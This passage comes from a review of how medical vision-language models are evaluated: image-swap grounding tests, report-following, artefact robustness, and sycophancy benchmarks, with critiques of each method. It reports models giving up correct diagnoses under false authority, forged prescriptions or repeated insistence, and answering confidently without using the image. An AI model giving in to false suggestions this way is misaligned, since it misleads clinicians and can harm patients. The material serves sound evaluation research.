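| Gemma-4-26B | 22.3% | 53.6% | 30.9 |
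| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 23.9% | 53.5% | 29.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 25.7% | 48.4% | 22.7 |
| Mistral-Small-4-119B | 13.6% | 15.0% | 1.4 |
| LLaVA-Med-7B | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| RAD-DINO classifier (image only) | 17.7% | 59.5% | 41.8 |

(Gemma's difference doesn't match its row exactly because it declined to answer a few of the swapped images.)

LLaVA-Med-7B, a medical model, answered "yes" to every question. Mistral's answers changed about as often when the finding stayed the same as when it changed. The other three VLMs used the X-ray, but less effectively than RAD-DINO, a simple classifier that takes only the image.

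The other two systems in the study received only the question. One of them, a text-only version of MedGemma-27B, got 55.3 per cent of all questions right, more than LLaVA-Med or Mistral did with the images. On a block of 452 questions where the finding was always present, it scored 91.8 per cent, because it nearly always answered "yes". *Balanced accuracy* removes this advantage by averaging the accuracy on cases where the right answer is "yes" with the accuracy on cases where it is "no", so always giving the same answer scores 50 per cent. On the questions that need the image, Gemma had a balanced accuracy of 63.4 per cent, against 53.0 per cent for the text-only MedGemma.

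The researchers used radiology reports to label the status of each finding. These reports contain mistakes, so some of the unchanged answers may have been right. But these mistakes can't explain most of the gap. On a balanced set of 200 cases, two radiologists agreed with the labels 86 and 82 per cent of the time, while the systems agreed with them 50 to 73 per cent of the time.

Swapping the whole X-ray can't show which part of it an answer was based on. For the 452 questions where radiologists had marked the finding on the image, Lotfinia and colleagues also blacked out the marked area. Gemma, MedGemma and Qwen changed between 17.5 and 33.5 per cent of their correct answers. When a patch of the same size covered a comparable area elsewhere, they changed 10 to 15 per cent. So the marked area matters, but most of the correct answers stayed the same when it was covered. Some of those unchanged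 answers were reasonable, because a disease can leave signs outside the marked area, and in 176 of the cases at least one other marked area stayed visible.

Gu and colleagues tried a similar swap on 40 NEJM questions, using new images that made one of the wrong options right. GPT-5 chose the newly correct option 51.7 per cent of the time, whereas it answered 83.3 per cent correctly with the original images. The researchers interpret the drop as reliance on learned associations between images and answers. That seems too strong, because guessing would score about 20 per cent, so GPT-5 must often have followed the new image. The researchers also concede that the new images may have been harder to read.

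### When the model also receives a written report

Most of the swapped X-rays so far came with little text. Drafting products receive much more, including earlier reports on the same patient. Cajas Ordóñez, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Modalens*, measured how a report affects a model's use of the image. Their test had four steps:

1. Take 3,199 chest X-rays from 293 patients in MIMIC-CXR and ask MedGemma-27B (the version that accepts images) 14 yes-or-no questions about each.
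2. Replace the X-ray with another one, in 99 per cent of cases an earlier or later X-ray of the same patient, and ask the same questions.
3. Run both images with the original X-ray's written report in the prompt.
4. Run both images again without the report.

When the image changed, 4.3 per cent of answers changed if the prompt included the report and 20.9 per cent if it did not. In a version with one question per case that also allowed the answer "Uncertain", the figures were 1.1 and 18.3 per cent. The extra option made little difference. The model never answered "Uncertain" without the report and did so in 1.5 per cent of cases with it, about equally often whether or not the report belonged to the image.

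The model was following the text. When the researchers rewrote the sentences about a finding to state the opposite, only about 4 per cent of its answers still matched the original report. Warning the model that the report might be wrong and might not describe the image had no clear effect on the share of answers that changed with the image, which was 1.5 per cent with the warning and 1.2 per cent without it. The researchers found the same pattern in two sizes of Qwen3.5 and in LLaVA-NeXT. When they asked these models the same six questions about every case, removing the report raised the share of answers that changed with the image by 13 to 21 percentage points.

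It is less clear how often the answers *should* have changed. According to the labels, the finding differed between the two X-rays in 9,347 of 44,786 trials, or 20.9 per cent. The model changed its answers at the same rate when it wasn't given the report, but not in the right trials. In a version of the test with neither the report nor the instruction to answer "yes" or "no", it changed its answer in 14.9 per cent of trials where the label differed and 17.7 per cent of trials where it didn't. By this measure, the model responded to the new image but hardly to whether the finding had changed.

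The labels come from reports, however, and results based on a separate image classifier were more favourable. Without the report in the prompt, MedGemma changed 37.4 per cent of its answers where the classifier detected a change in the finding and 12.1 per cent where it detected none. With the report, these rates fell to 7.2 and 4.4 per cent, so including it suppressed changes that the new image probably justified.

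A product that reads earlier reports could repeat an old finding in this way, or leave out a new one. Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues' data include 1,038 similar pairs, in which the model received a report together with a *later* X-ray of the same patient on which the finding had a different label. Its answer matched the old report 90 per cent of the time. In another breakdown, of 188 pairs where the later X-ray had a finding that the old report didn't mention, the figure was 82 per cent. The model was given no dates, but telling it that the report described an earlier study barely helped, raising the share of changed answers from 1.2 to 1.7 per cent across all cases.

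Following the report may still be sensible when a model reads images poorly, because the report is a radiologist's reading. MedGemma's balanced accuracy was 66.5 per cent from the image alone, 77.0 per cent from the report alone and 71.7 per cent from both, though the answer key came from the reports, which favours the text. Nobody read the images independently for the study, so it can't show how many of the unchanged answers were mistakes. All the X-rays with reports came from one hospital, and the researchers tested open models, not commercial products. A manufacturer that dates its earlier reports and trains its model to compare visits might do much better. It could show this with the same kind of swap, pairing an old report that mentions fluid with a new X-ray on which the fluid has gone.

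### Noise, movement and bad positioning

Hospital images are often imperfect because patients move, detectors add noise, or part of the chest ends up outside the frame. Cheng, Ong and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the robustness of vision-language models to medical image artefacts*, used software to add such faults, called artefacts, to 200 images of each of three types, half normal and half showing disease. Three of the artefacts alter brightness: random noise, motion, and a "bias field", which makes the image unevenly bright. The other two are rotation and cropping.

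Each artefact had a weak and a strong setting. The weak setting was meant to leave the image readable, so the model's diagnosis should stay the same. The strong setting was meant to make a diagnosis impossible, so the model should report poor image quality. The researchers tested GPT-4o, two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.2, MedGemma and BiomedCLIP. BiomedCLIP is a medical model that only scores how well given categories match an image.

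| Image and task | Accuracy on original images | Relative change with weak artefacts | Strong artefacts that models flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain MRI, tumour | 64.5% | −3.3% | 19.4% |
| Retinal scan (OCT), macular disease | 60.2% | −9.1% | 12.8% |
| Chest X-ray, pneumonia or COVID-19 | 60.4% | −10.5% | 11.5% |

These losses are relative, so the 10.5 per cent loss on chest X-rays is a fall of about 6 percentage points from an average accuracy of 60.4 per cent. Random guessing would score 50 per cent on this task, so the artefacts removed more than half of the models' average lead over chance. Random noise reduced accuracy more than the other artefacts did, especially on chest X-rays, where weak noise cut BiomedCLIP's accuracy from 76.0 to 46.6 per cent.

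Some scores rose when the scans were altered. Cropping improved the accuracy of one version of Claude on brain MRI by 13.3 per cent, perhaps because it removed empty background. A bias field improved GPT-4o's accuracy by 8.9 per cent, and Cheng and colleagues suspect that this was because GPT-4o refused fewer questions about the altered scans. They counted refusals as wrong answers, so a model could score higher by refusing less, without reading the images any better.

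The failure to flag unreadable images is more worrying, and the prompt partly caused it. When the prompt required the answer to be only a category, the later version of Claude flagged just 5.1 per cent of one set of severely distorted MRI scans, compared with 62.9 per cent when it could answer freely. A manufacturer that restricts its product to "yes" or "no" may therefore remove the model's only way to abstain. But free answers can be inconsistent. When MedGemma reasoned step by step about chest X-rays, its conclusion contradicted its reasoning in 20 per cent of cases, and in 43 per cent after the researchers added weak motion to the images.

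None of the models is newer than 2025, so these figures shouldn't stand in for a current product's results. Repeating the tests with newer models also wouldn't fix two weaknesses in the method. The researchers set the strength of each artefact in advance, so a "weak" artefact could still hide a small lesion. For a fair test, radiologists would have to read the altered images too and mark the point at which they can no longer see the finding. The software also added only one artefact at a time, but an image of a restless patient taken on a portable machine may have several. *CoDA* (2026), which chains together clinically plausible changes, reports failures that tests of single changes often miss.

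Cheng and colleagues partly addressed this by testing the models on retinal photographs with real artefacts, from a Chinese dataset covering 147 hospitals. MedGemma's accuracy was 41 per cent lower in relative terms on the poorer photographs than on the good ones, but it flagged 78 per cent of the unreadable ones. However, the good and poor photographs were different images, so the disease may have been harder to detect in the poor group for reasons other than image quality. Synthetic artefacts avoid this problem because the tester can compare the same image with and without the artefact.

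In *VSF-Med*, Sadanandan and Behzadan (2025) tried to combine many weaknesses in one score. They generated more than 30,000 test cases from 5,000 radiology images by adding manipulative prompts or image changes intended to be imperceptible. Two language models then rated each response from 0 to 4 on eight kinds of vulnerability, from privacy leaks to the effect on medical decisions, for a maximum total of 32. The score isn't ready for regulatory use. The paper contradicts itself on how similar the altered images must be to the originals, requiring at least 0.85 in one passage and at most 0.85 in another, and its "high" and "critical" risk tiers overlap. It also reports its main results in standard deviations, which can show that one model is more vulnerable than another in the same test, but not how often it would mislead a doctor.

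### Other scanners, hospitals and patients

Adding noise to an image doesn't change the patient, scanner or hospital, all of which change together when a product moves to a new hospital. *What Do Medical Vision-Language Models Learn in Radiology?* (2026) explains that a model may have learnt regularities in one hospital's scanners, X-ray views or paperwork that don't hold elsewhere. A VLM can learn these from text as well as images. *Robust Pre-Training of Medical Vision-and-Language Models with Domain-Invariant Multi-Modal Masked Reconstruction* (2026) argues that developers should train specifically for such differences, because the common method of hiding random parts of the training data doesn't reliably produce a model that copes with them.

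Lotfinia and colleagues repeated their swaps on 1,380 questions from CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays from Stanford. LLaVA-Med still ignored the image, Mistral's answers still didn't follow the finding, and the other systems still used the image. This suggests that a serious grounding fault found at one hospital will appear at another. But both collections come from large American teaching hospitals, and the agreement doesn't show that accuracy would hold up in a small clinic or another country.

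Gemma's results also varied between groups of patients within the original collection. Staff usually take a chest X-ray from behind while the patient stands, or from the front, often with a portable machine, when the patient is too ill to get up. When the researchers blacked out the marked finding, Gemma changed 72 per cent of its correct answers on X-rays taken from behind and only 21 per cent on those taken from the front. That would be a serious weakness in an emergency department, but the two groups contained different mixes of findings and the researchers didn't adjust for this. In the swap test the gap was much smaller, at 58 against 51 per cent, though it appeared again in CheXpert. Gemma also followed the image less in older patients. After the opposite-status swap it changed 61 per cent of its correct answers for patients under 50 and 48 per cent for those aged 70 and over, but this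 difference was not significant in CheXpert.

Comparisons between groups of patients are easy to misread. The largest accuracy gap between women and men in the study was 5.9 points, for DeepSeek-R1-7B, which received only the text of the questions, so the gap can't have come from how it read women's X-rays. More likely, the questions about women and men had different mixes of right answers. A tester who finds such a gap in a VLM should check whether a text-only model has it too.

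Researchers can isolate the effect of the scanner by scanning the same people on several machines. *Dataset-Specific Encoding of Image Content Underlies Cross-Dataset Failure* (2026), a paper on brain MRI models, cites a "travelling-heads" study of this kind, along with work on mammography and on whether medical models generalise to African brains. These studies concern foundation models for images, so their results don't carry over directly to a VLM's written answers. Repeated scanning is also hard to justify for X-rays and CT, because every extra image exposes a healthy volunteer to radiation. For those, testers mostly have to compare different patients at different hospitals, matched as closely as possible on age, X-ray view and findings.

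## Tests that put the model under social pressure

A pressure test keeps the image and the question fixed and adds someone's opinion. For the emergency patient, the tester first asks whether the X-ray shows a pneumothorax and records the model's answer that there is a small one on the left. The tester then asks again with a false suggestion, for example that the patient thinks his lungs are fine, that a senior radiologist has called the X-ray normal, or that several colleagues agree there is no air. A change to "no" is a corrupting flip. After many such cases, the tester can calculate the resistance rate.

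The tester can put the suggestion in the question that opens a new session, much as a referral note might already name a diagnosis. The tester can also send it as a reply to the model's answer, as a colleague might dispute a finding. The two designs can give different results because only the second includes the model's earlier answer in the conversation.

The tester should also send a neutral message, such as "Please answer the question again." Without this comparison, the tester would attribute random variation to pressure.

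### False opinions in the question

Yuan, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *EchoBench*, put false opinions into questions about 2,122 medical images. The images cover 18 clinical departments and 20 imaging types. Each comes with a multiple-choice question about the diagnosis, with one right option and one to four wrong ones. The researchers prepared 90 prompts, ten for each of nine kinds of bias:

- Patients rely on something they read online, on a hospital in a more developed region, or on what a friend or relative told them.
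- Doctors are overconfident, generalise from a recent case, or assume that their colleagues agree.
- Medical students apply the textbook rigidly, defer to a professor, or fix on a case they remember.

The researchers tested 24 models and defined the sycophancy rate as the share of all answers that matched the user's wrong suggestion. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the lowest rate of the eight commercial models, at 45.98 per cent, while GPT-4.1 had 59.15 per cent. A small open model, DeepSeek-VL-7B, had a lower rate than either, at 38.51 per cent. In the detailed results, two of the four medical models exceeded 95 per cent, LLaVA-Med (98.75 per cent) and Qilin-Med-VL-Chat (97.71 per cent), although the abstract says that most did. RadFM had 77 per cent and MedDr 58 per cent.

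These rates overstate how many answers the models changed, because a model may have already chosen the wrong option before the user suggested it. LLaVA-Med matched the wrong suggestion 98.75 per cent of the time but changed only 70.71 per cent of its answers, so at least 28 per cent of its answers had matched the suggestion before the user made it. A model with Claude's accuracy of 57 per cent and three equally likely wrong options would match the suggestion about 14 per cent of the time even if it ignored the user completely.

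The published figures still put limits on the resistance rate. Without pressure, LLaVA-Med answered 32.75 per cent of the questions correctly. Under pressure, only 1.25 per cent of its answers differed from the wrong suggestion, so it kept at most 4 per cent of its correct answers. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the same reasoning gives a resistance rate between 34 and 95 per cent, which is too wide a range for a regulator or buyer to use.

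Yuan and colleagues also kept only the prompts that had produced sycophantic answers in trial runs, so ordinary users may well mislead the models less often than these rates suggest.

The researchers conclude that models are particularly susceptible to authority, because the highest rates came from online information, overconfident doctors and deference to professors. The evidence for this is weak. Averaged over the 24 models, the rates for the nine types of pressure range only from 68 per cent, for friends and relatives, to 76 per cent, for online information, which is a doubtful example of authority. For GPT-4o, the overconfident doctor was the least effective of the nine.

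### Pushback after a correct answer

Xu, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking and Mitigating Sycophancy in Medical Vision Language Models*, applied pressure only after a model had answered correctly. Their benchmark has 4,995 questions from PathVQA, SLAKE and VQA-RAD, each with four options. They sent 16 models seven kinds of follow-up message and counted any change from the correct answer as a flip. Subtracting this flip rate from 100 per cent gives the resistance rate. (The paper uses "resistance rate" for something else, the share of failures that a remedy prevents.)

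| Type of pressure | Content of the message | Average flip rate, 16 models | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert correction | A senior expert calls the answer inconsistent with medical knowledge | 60.4% | 59.7% |
| Social consensus | Other experts and software chose a different option | 58.8% | 29.2% |
| Authority | The consultant in charge recommends changing the answer | 58.8% | 36.4% |
| Emotional | The family is anxious and hopes for better news | 57.7% | 38.2% |
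| Ethical and economic | A mistake could harm the patient and waste resources | 55.8% | 27.4% |
| Technological doubt | The image may be of poor quality | 55.7% | 31.3% |
| Mimicry | Some features might support a particular wrong option | 54.4% | 32.5% |

On average, expert correction was the most effective type of pressure and mimicry the least. The published averages differ by up to 3 points from averages recalculated from the individual models' results, but these two types rank first and last in both.

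Individual models responded very differently to different kinds of pressure, which the averages do not show. Qwen2.5-VL-32B changed 76.2 per cent of its correct answers when the consultant intervened, but only 24.6 per cent when the message pointed to a particular wrong option. A vendor who tested only the second kind of pressure could present this model as fairly resistant. Across the models, the flip rates for these two kinds were negatively correlated (−0.51), so a tester needs to apply several kinds of pressure.

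It is less clear how much of this is sycophancy. Six of the seven messages don't name a wrong answer, and several are reasonable requests to check the image again. The authority message includes an instruction to base the decision on the medical evidence. A model that picked one of the four options at random after each message would change its answer 75 per cent of the time, and MedDR's flip rate was between 74.3 and 76.1 per cent for every type of pressure. Its failure may therefore have little to do with deference, and a neutral follow-up message would have shown whether it did.

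The selection of questions also inflates the rates. The researchers first ran representative models and kept only questions on which pressure had changed a correct answer. This makes the test demanding, but a flip rate of 60 per cent on these questions doesn't mean that pressure from an expert would change 60 per cent of a model's correct answers in a clinic. Some of the options are also nonsensical, so a switch to one of them is poor evidence that the model is deferring to a senior doctor. One published example asks how many infarcts (areas of dead tissue) an image shows and offers "hematologic", "2", "four" and "yes".

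Xu and colleagues attribute the flips to a shift in *attention*, the weights that determine how much each token influences the processing of the others. In the LLaVA and Qwen models they examined, the average weight on the pressure text rose from 0.045 to 0.076. But the shift may accompany the flips without explaining them, because its size doesn't correspond well to the flip rates. Attention rose by 87 per cent under authority pressure and by only 18 per cent under technological doubt, yet the average flip rates were similar, at 58.8 and 55.7 per cent.

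### A specialist's opinion and newer models

Geduk, Çapar and Hasırcı (2026), in *Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology*, tested ChatGPT-5.3, Gemini 3, Grok 4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V3.2 in March 2026. They wrote 200 cases in Turkish about diseases of the mouth and jaw, 100 with an image and 100 with only a written description. The models had to name the most likely diagnosis in their own words, so they couldn't get hints from a list of options.

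Each model received every case in three versions, each in a separate session. The neutral version contained no suggestion. The misleading version added that the finding "is thought to be associated with" a particular wrong diagnosis. The authoritative version added a statement, attributed to an oral and maxillofacial radiologist, that the finding was consistent with the same wrong diagnosis. Two specialists had checked that each wrong diagnosis was plausible for the case.

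Average accuracy fell from 58.8 per cent with the neutral prompt to 35.5 per cent with the authoritative one. Gemini had the highest accuracy without pressure, 65.0 per cent, but dropped to 32.5 per cent when the specialist disagreed. DeepSeek lost the least, 15.5 points, and had the highest accuracy under authoritative pressure, 44.0 per cent. A buyer who looked only at accuracy without pressure would have chosen Gemini, one of the models that pressure affected most.

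The models adopted the wrong diagnosis in between 12.5 per cent (Grok, misleading prompt) and 54.0 per cent (Gemini, authoritative prompt) of all answers. Geduk and colleagues also counted corrupting flips. With the authoritative prompt, ChatGPT adopted the wrong diagnosis in about 52 per cent of the cases it had answered correctly without pressure, so its resistance rate was at most about 48 per cent.

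Attributing the suggestion to a specialist multiplied the odds of sycophancy by 2.92. If a model followed the plain suggestion in 20 per cent of cases, this would raise the share to about 42 per cent, because the multiplier applies to the odds (20 to 80) and not to the share itself. The comparison is stronger evidence about authority than the one in EchoBench, because only the presentation of the wrong diagnosis changed.

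The models' stated confidence was a poor guide to whether their answers were right under pressure. On a scale from 0 to 100, average confidence fell from 89.6 to 76.7 under authoritative pressure, less than accuracy did. With the neutral prompt, the models were about 3.5 points more confident when they were right than when they were wrong. Under authoritative pressure, the difference was not significant. A doctor who has just contradicted the model therefore can't use its stated confidence to judge whether to reconsider.

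Overall, the models were about as susceptible to social pressure when they had an image to check against as when they had only text.

The researchers ran each prompt only once, so some changes may be random. They also left the models' extended reasoning modes off, and a model might do better with more time to reason. Random variation is unlikely to explain the main result, because it would rarely lead a model to the exact diagnosis that the prompt suggested, and would be unlikely to do so more often when a specialist had suggested it. The results apply to the model versions available that month.

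Different tests also give very different rates. Geduk and colleagues cite a preprint on 200 clinical scenarios that found sycophancy in 7.1 per cent of cases across five frontier models, most often with vulnerable users such as a medical student. They also cite *SycEval*, which reported 58.19 per cent. A manufacturer's sycophancy rate therefore means little without the prompts, the cases and the denominator.

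### Forged documents

A user may back up a claim with a document. In *Seeing Through the Forgery Is Not Enough*, Ahmed, Biswas and colleagues (2026) tested this with 400 yes-or-no questions about real CT, MRI and X-ray images. When one of four small open models answered correctly, a scripted user asserted the opposite for up to ten messages. In half the conversations, the user also attached an image of a fake prescription with the wrong answer in its "Diagnosis" field. The forgery was crude, with placeholder names for the doctor and patient.

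The researchers used three scripts. In the first, the user simply insists. In the second, the user cites a neighbour, a nurse and then a doctor. In the third, the user cites radiologists and hospital boards. The combinations of models, scripts and other conditions produced 19,200 conversations. In the main setting, the models abandoned 80.1 per cent of 6,488 correct answers. The rate ranged from 54.1 per cent for Qwen3-VL-8B to 99.6 per cent for MedGemma-4B.

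A model had up to ten chances to change its answer, so these rates aren't comparable with those from tests that use a single message. But most models changed their answers quickly. Across all conditions, about half of the correct answers changed after the first message, and nearly all the changes came within three messages.

The prescription had opposite effects on two of the models.

| Model and script | Flip rate, words only | Flip rate, with prescription |
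|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, insistence | 45.9% | 89.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, neighbour to doctor | 74.2% | 82.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, specialists | 90.7% | 89.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, insistence | 60.3% | 48.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, neighbour to doctor | 49.1% | 38.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, specialists | 77.7% | 50.9% |

For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, only the increase under insistence is statistically significant, but for Qwen3-VL-8B all three decreases are. Ahmed and colleagues asked each opening question six times. These effects remained when they used only the questions that a model had answered correctly every time, so random variation can't explain them. A test that used only words would have underestimated the risk for one model and overestimated it for the other.

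The researchers suggest that the forged prescription makes Qwen3-VL-8B re-examine the scan. They cite questions that the model first answered wrongly. When the user then asserted the same wrong answer, the model switched to the correct one in 47 per cent of cases without the prescription and 70 per cent with it. But the script doesn't fit these cases well, because its opening message in the insistence version begins "I don't think that's right" and then endorses the answer the model has just given. A model that changes its answer whenever a user objects would also end up with the correct one.

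In 915 conversations, a model dismissed the forged prescription as evidence and still gave the correct answer, but in 40 per cent of them it later changed its answer. The figure was 77 per cent for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 11 per cent for Qwen3-VL-8B. Some replies contradicted themselves. In one, Qwen3-VL-8B wrote that the prescription was fictional and that the scan clearly showed both kidneys, but still gave the prescription's answer, "No". An evaluator who grades the explanation could pass a reply with the wrong answer.

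The *system prompt*, the operator's instructions to the model before the conversation starts, can also affect the flip rate. In a second setting, the researchers added a statement to it that all documents were synthetic and that no answer would affect real care. With the specialist script and no prescription, this reduced Qwen3-VL-8B's flip rate from 77.8 to 47.3 per cent, but with the insistence script and the prescription, it raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's from 89.4 to 99.6 per cent. Testers should therefore use the system prompt of the product on sale. Both system prompts in the study required a "yes" or "no" and forbade the model to decline or suggest consulting a healthcare provider, so the models couldn't respond to the conflict by asking for a human review.

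### The position of the text

A model may also follow a suggestion simply because it is in the prompt, regardless of who made it. To examine this, Bhowal, Basu and colleagues (2026), in *Position, Not Provenance*, asked LLaVA-Med and MedGemma-4B to explain their answers to questions from VQA-RAD. Another language model then changed one clinical detail in each explanation, such as whether a finding was present, so that the explanation implied a different answer. The researchers returned the edited explanations to the models in several ways and counted how often the models adopted the implied answers.

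| Where the edited text stood | LLaVA-Med | MedGemma-4B |
|---|---|---|
| At the start of the model's own reply | 73.5% | 61.6% |
| In the prompt, as "Evidence" | 34.3% | 46.9% |
| In the prompt, as a senior radiologist's note | 24.2% | 46.1% |
| In the prompt, as a medical student's note | 24.0% | 42.5% |
| In the prompt, as "Your own earlier finding" | 16.0% | 45.9% |

LLaVA-Med followed the senior radiologist and the student about equally often, and an anonymous piece of evidence more often than either. MedGemma followed the senior radiologist's note in 46 per cent of cases, only 3.6 percentage points more than the student's. If the researchers had tested only the senior radiologist's note, they could have attributed all of the 46 per cent to deference to authority.

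The position of the edited explanation had a much larger effect than its named source, at least in LLaVA-Med. The model adopted 73.5 per cent of the edits when the explanation was placed at the start of its reply, as if the model had just written it, but only 16.0 per cent when the prompt labelled the explanation as the model's own earlier finding. Harmless paraphrases of the original explanation changed at most 3.3 per cent of answers in either model, so the clinical edits caused most of the changes.

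The researchers tested only two models and altered the models' reasoning instead of having a user argue with them, so their result doesn't show that sycophancy is an illusion. It does show that a rate from one kind of prompt can't be attributed to authority without a comparison. In EchoBench, the wording changes along with the supposed speaker, so the speaker's effect is hard to isolate. A better test uses the same sentence in the same place and changes only the source, with an anonymous version for comparison.

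The order of events may matter for a similar reason. In *Why LLMs Give In* (Ping and colleagues, 2026), a study of text-only medical conversations cited by Ahmed and colleagues, fabricated sources increased sycophancy when they came with the question but reduced it when they came after the model had answered. A hospital whose software inserts the referral note before the first question should test that arrangement, since a test of later disagreement may give a different result.

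### When the model should give way

The main objection to these tests is that deferring to a doctor can be rational. Suppose a model is right about a yes-or-no question 80 per cent of the time and a doctor 90 per cent of the time, and their errors are independent. In 100 cases:

- both are right in 72 (0.8 × 0.9);
- only the doctor is right in 18 (0.2 × 0.9);
- only the model is right in 8 (0.8 × 0.1);
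- both are wrong in 2 (0.2 × 0.1).

The model and the doctor disagree in 26 cases, and the model is right in 8 of them, or 31 per cent. Without other information, the model's answer is more likely to be wrong than right when this doctor contradicts it. In practice, their errors are probably not independent, because some images are difficult for everyone, and this strengthens the objection. If both were wrong in 5 cases instead of 2, with the same overall accuracy, the model alone would be right in 5 and the doctor alone in 15, so the model would be right in only 25 per cent of disagreements.

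The objection is weaker when the user is less reliable. Against a patient who is right 60 per cent of the time, the same model would be right in 73 per cent of disagreements. The objection is also weaker when the image is clear. If the model is 98 per cent accurate on clear images and the doctor is still 90 per cent accurate, the model is right in 84 per cent of disagreements about them. So a model should give way more readily when it is unsure. Consistent with this, Yuan and colleagues found lower sycophancy in departments where the models were more accurate. GPT-4.1 followed the wrong suggestion 27 per cent of the time in neurosurgery and 93 per cent in haematology. Some of what the benchmark counts as sycophancy could therefore be a reasonable response to uncertainty.

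But a model that always defers to the doctor is useless as a second reader. In the example, it would end up with the doctor's accuracy of 90 per cent and would never alert the doctor to the 8 mistakes it had avoided. If it never deferred, it would stay at 80 per cent. If it kept 80 per cent of its right answers when the doctor was wrong and accepted 80 per cent of the doctor's true corrections, its final accuracy would be 72 + 6.4 + 14.4, or 92.8 per cent, which is better than either alone. To do this, it has to distinguish true corrections from false ones. Tests with only false suggestions can't measure that, because a model that rejected every suggestion would get a perfect score.

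Yuan and colleagues used a somewhat fairer test, in which they also gave eight commercial models hints after a wrong first answer. Only some of the hints contained the right answer. The table shows five of the models.

| Model | Matched a wrong suggestion | Corrected a wrong answer, right answer supplied | Corrected a wrong answer, no answer supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 46.0% | 91.2% | 56.4% |
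| GPT-4o | 57.8% | 48.1% | 47.2% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 58.4% | 96.0% | 51.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 59.2% | 17.4% | 39.9% |
| Qwen-VL-Plus | 79.2% | 22.7% | 17.6% |

Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4.1 agreed with wrong suggestions at almost the same high rate (first column), but Gemini accepted nearly every true correction and GPT-4.1 only about one in six. Oddly, GPT-4.1 corrected itself more often when the hint didn't contain the answer, which may be due to the hint's wording. The first column comes from different prompts than the other two, so it can only be compared with them roughly.

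When the hint contained no answer, many models changed more answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right. The researchers call this *overcorrection* and interpret it as a sign of unstable reasoning. But counting the changes exaggerates the problem for accurate models. GPT-4.1 began with about 66% of its answers right, so it had roughly twice as many right answers to lose as wrong ones to correct. Luck also affects the correction rates. With four options, a model that drops its wrong answer and guesses among the other three will be right a third of the time.

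Two separate rates avoid the first problem:

- Corrupting flip rate = right answers that become wrong after a false suggestion ÷ right answers that received a false suggestion
- Corrective flip rate = wrong answers that become right after a true correction ÷ wrong answers that received a true correction

The true and false suggestions should have the same wording, position and claimed source, so that only the image distinguishes them. A model that always follows the user would then have corrective and corrupting rates of 100 per cent, and one that never does would have rates of zero. A doctor needs a model with a high corrective rate and a low corrupting rate. Neither Geduk and colleagues nor Ahmed and colleagues tested true corrections, so their results show how often the models gave up correct answers, but not whether a model that resisted would also have accepted a correction from a doctor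 who was right.

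## What combined tests reveal

A model can score well on one behaviour because of a fault in another. For example, its flip rate may be low because it ignores the X-ray. Three studies from 2026 looked for such cases by measuring two behaviours together, and one also combined its measurements into a single safety index.

### Sorting cases by stability and image use

*Consistent but Dangerous*, a March 2026 paper by the researchers who built PSF-Med, tested each question about a chest X-ray in several wordings, and then once more without the image. It used the results to sort every case into one of four classes.

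| | Answer changes without the image | Answer stays the same without the image |
|---|---|---|
| Same answer to every wording | Ideal | Dangerous |
| Answer varies with the wording | Fragile | Worst |

The researchers tested MedGemma-4B and LLaVA-Rad as published, and three versions they had trained further to be more consistent. They used 98 questions from MIMIC-CXR, about half with the right answer "yes", and 861 from PadChest, where "yes" was right 81 per cent of the time. LLaVA-Rad gave usable results for 78 of the MIMIC-CXR questions and 732 of the PadChest questions.

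| Model and question set | Ideal | Fragile | Dangerous | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-4B, MIMIC-CXR | 31.6% | 13.3% | 25.5% | 29.6% |
| MedGemma-4B, PadChest | 9.3% | 47.9% | 9.1% | 33.8% |
| LLaVA-Rad, MIMIC-CXR | 3.8% | 16.7% | 65.4% | 14.1% |
| LLaVA-Rad, PadChest | 0% | 0.7% | 98.5% | 0.8% |
| All five versions, both sets | 12.1% | 17.3% | 52.6% | 18.0% |

The Fragile and Worst shares add up to the any-paraphrase flip rate. LLaVA-Rad's flip rate on PadChest was therefore only 1.5 per cent, the lowest in the study, but the model gave the same answer without the X-ray for 99 per cent of the questions. In PSF-Med, Sadanandan and Behzadan also found that MedGemma-27B, which had the lowest flip rate on questions about whether a finding was present, gave the same answer when shown a blank image 85 per cent of the time.

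Across the ten combinations of model version and question set, the flip rate and the Dangerous share had a correlation of −0.89. The definitions produce part of this correlation, because only stable answers can count as Dangerous and a model that flips more has fewer of them. A fairer measure is the share of all answers that stay the same without the image. Its correlation with the flip rate, calculated from the published counts, is −0.83, so the definitions don't explain the whole pattern. But the pattern comes from only ten results and two families of models.

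The class names are misleading. On PadChest, only 13 of the 455 "Ideal" answers were right, compared with 81 per cent of the "Dangerous" ones. When a model's answers to a yes-or-no question differ with and without the image, exactly one of them is right, so MedGemma-4B's accuracy without the X-rays can be calculated from the published accuracy figures. It was right on about 98 per cent of the PadChest questions without the X-rays, but on only 42 per cent with them.

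The wording of the questions must have revealed most of the answers. If a perfect reader of X-rays gave the same answers as MedGemma without the image, it would keep 98 per cent of them after seeing the image. Those answers would all be correct, but the method would class them all as Dangerous. The paper recommends flagging any model with more than half of its answers in this class, so its rule would flag the perfect reader.

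The MIMIC-CXR results are better evidence of a fault because the right answers were about evenly split. If the wording of the questions gives no clue, a model that read every X-ray correctly would give the same answer without the image about half the time, but LLaVA-Rad did so 79 per cent of the time. Testers can avoid the problem of unevenly split answers on any question set by swapping in an X-ray with the opposite finding, as Lotfinia and colleagues did.

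The models' confidence was higher for Dangerous answers than for Fragile ones. A hospital that filtered out low-confidence answers would therefore not catch the answers that ignore the image.

### Measuring hallucination and sycophancy together

Aranya and Desai (2026), in *To Agree or To Be Right?*, compared sycophancy (giving in to pressure) with hallucination (describing findings that the image doesn't show). They tested three general-purpose and three medical VLMs, which they describe as having 7 to 8 billion parameters, on 1,151 cases from VQA-RAD, SLAKE and PathVQA. They concluded that the models that hallucinated least were the most sycophantic.

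Their measure of hallucination, L-VASE, works in four steps:

1. Blur the image slightly, blur another copy heavily, and give both to the model.
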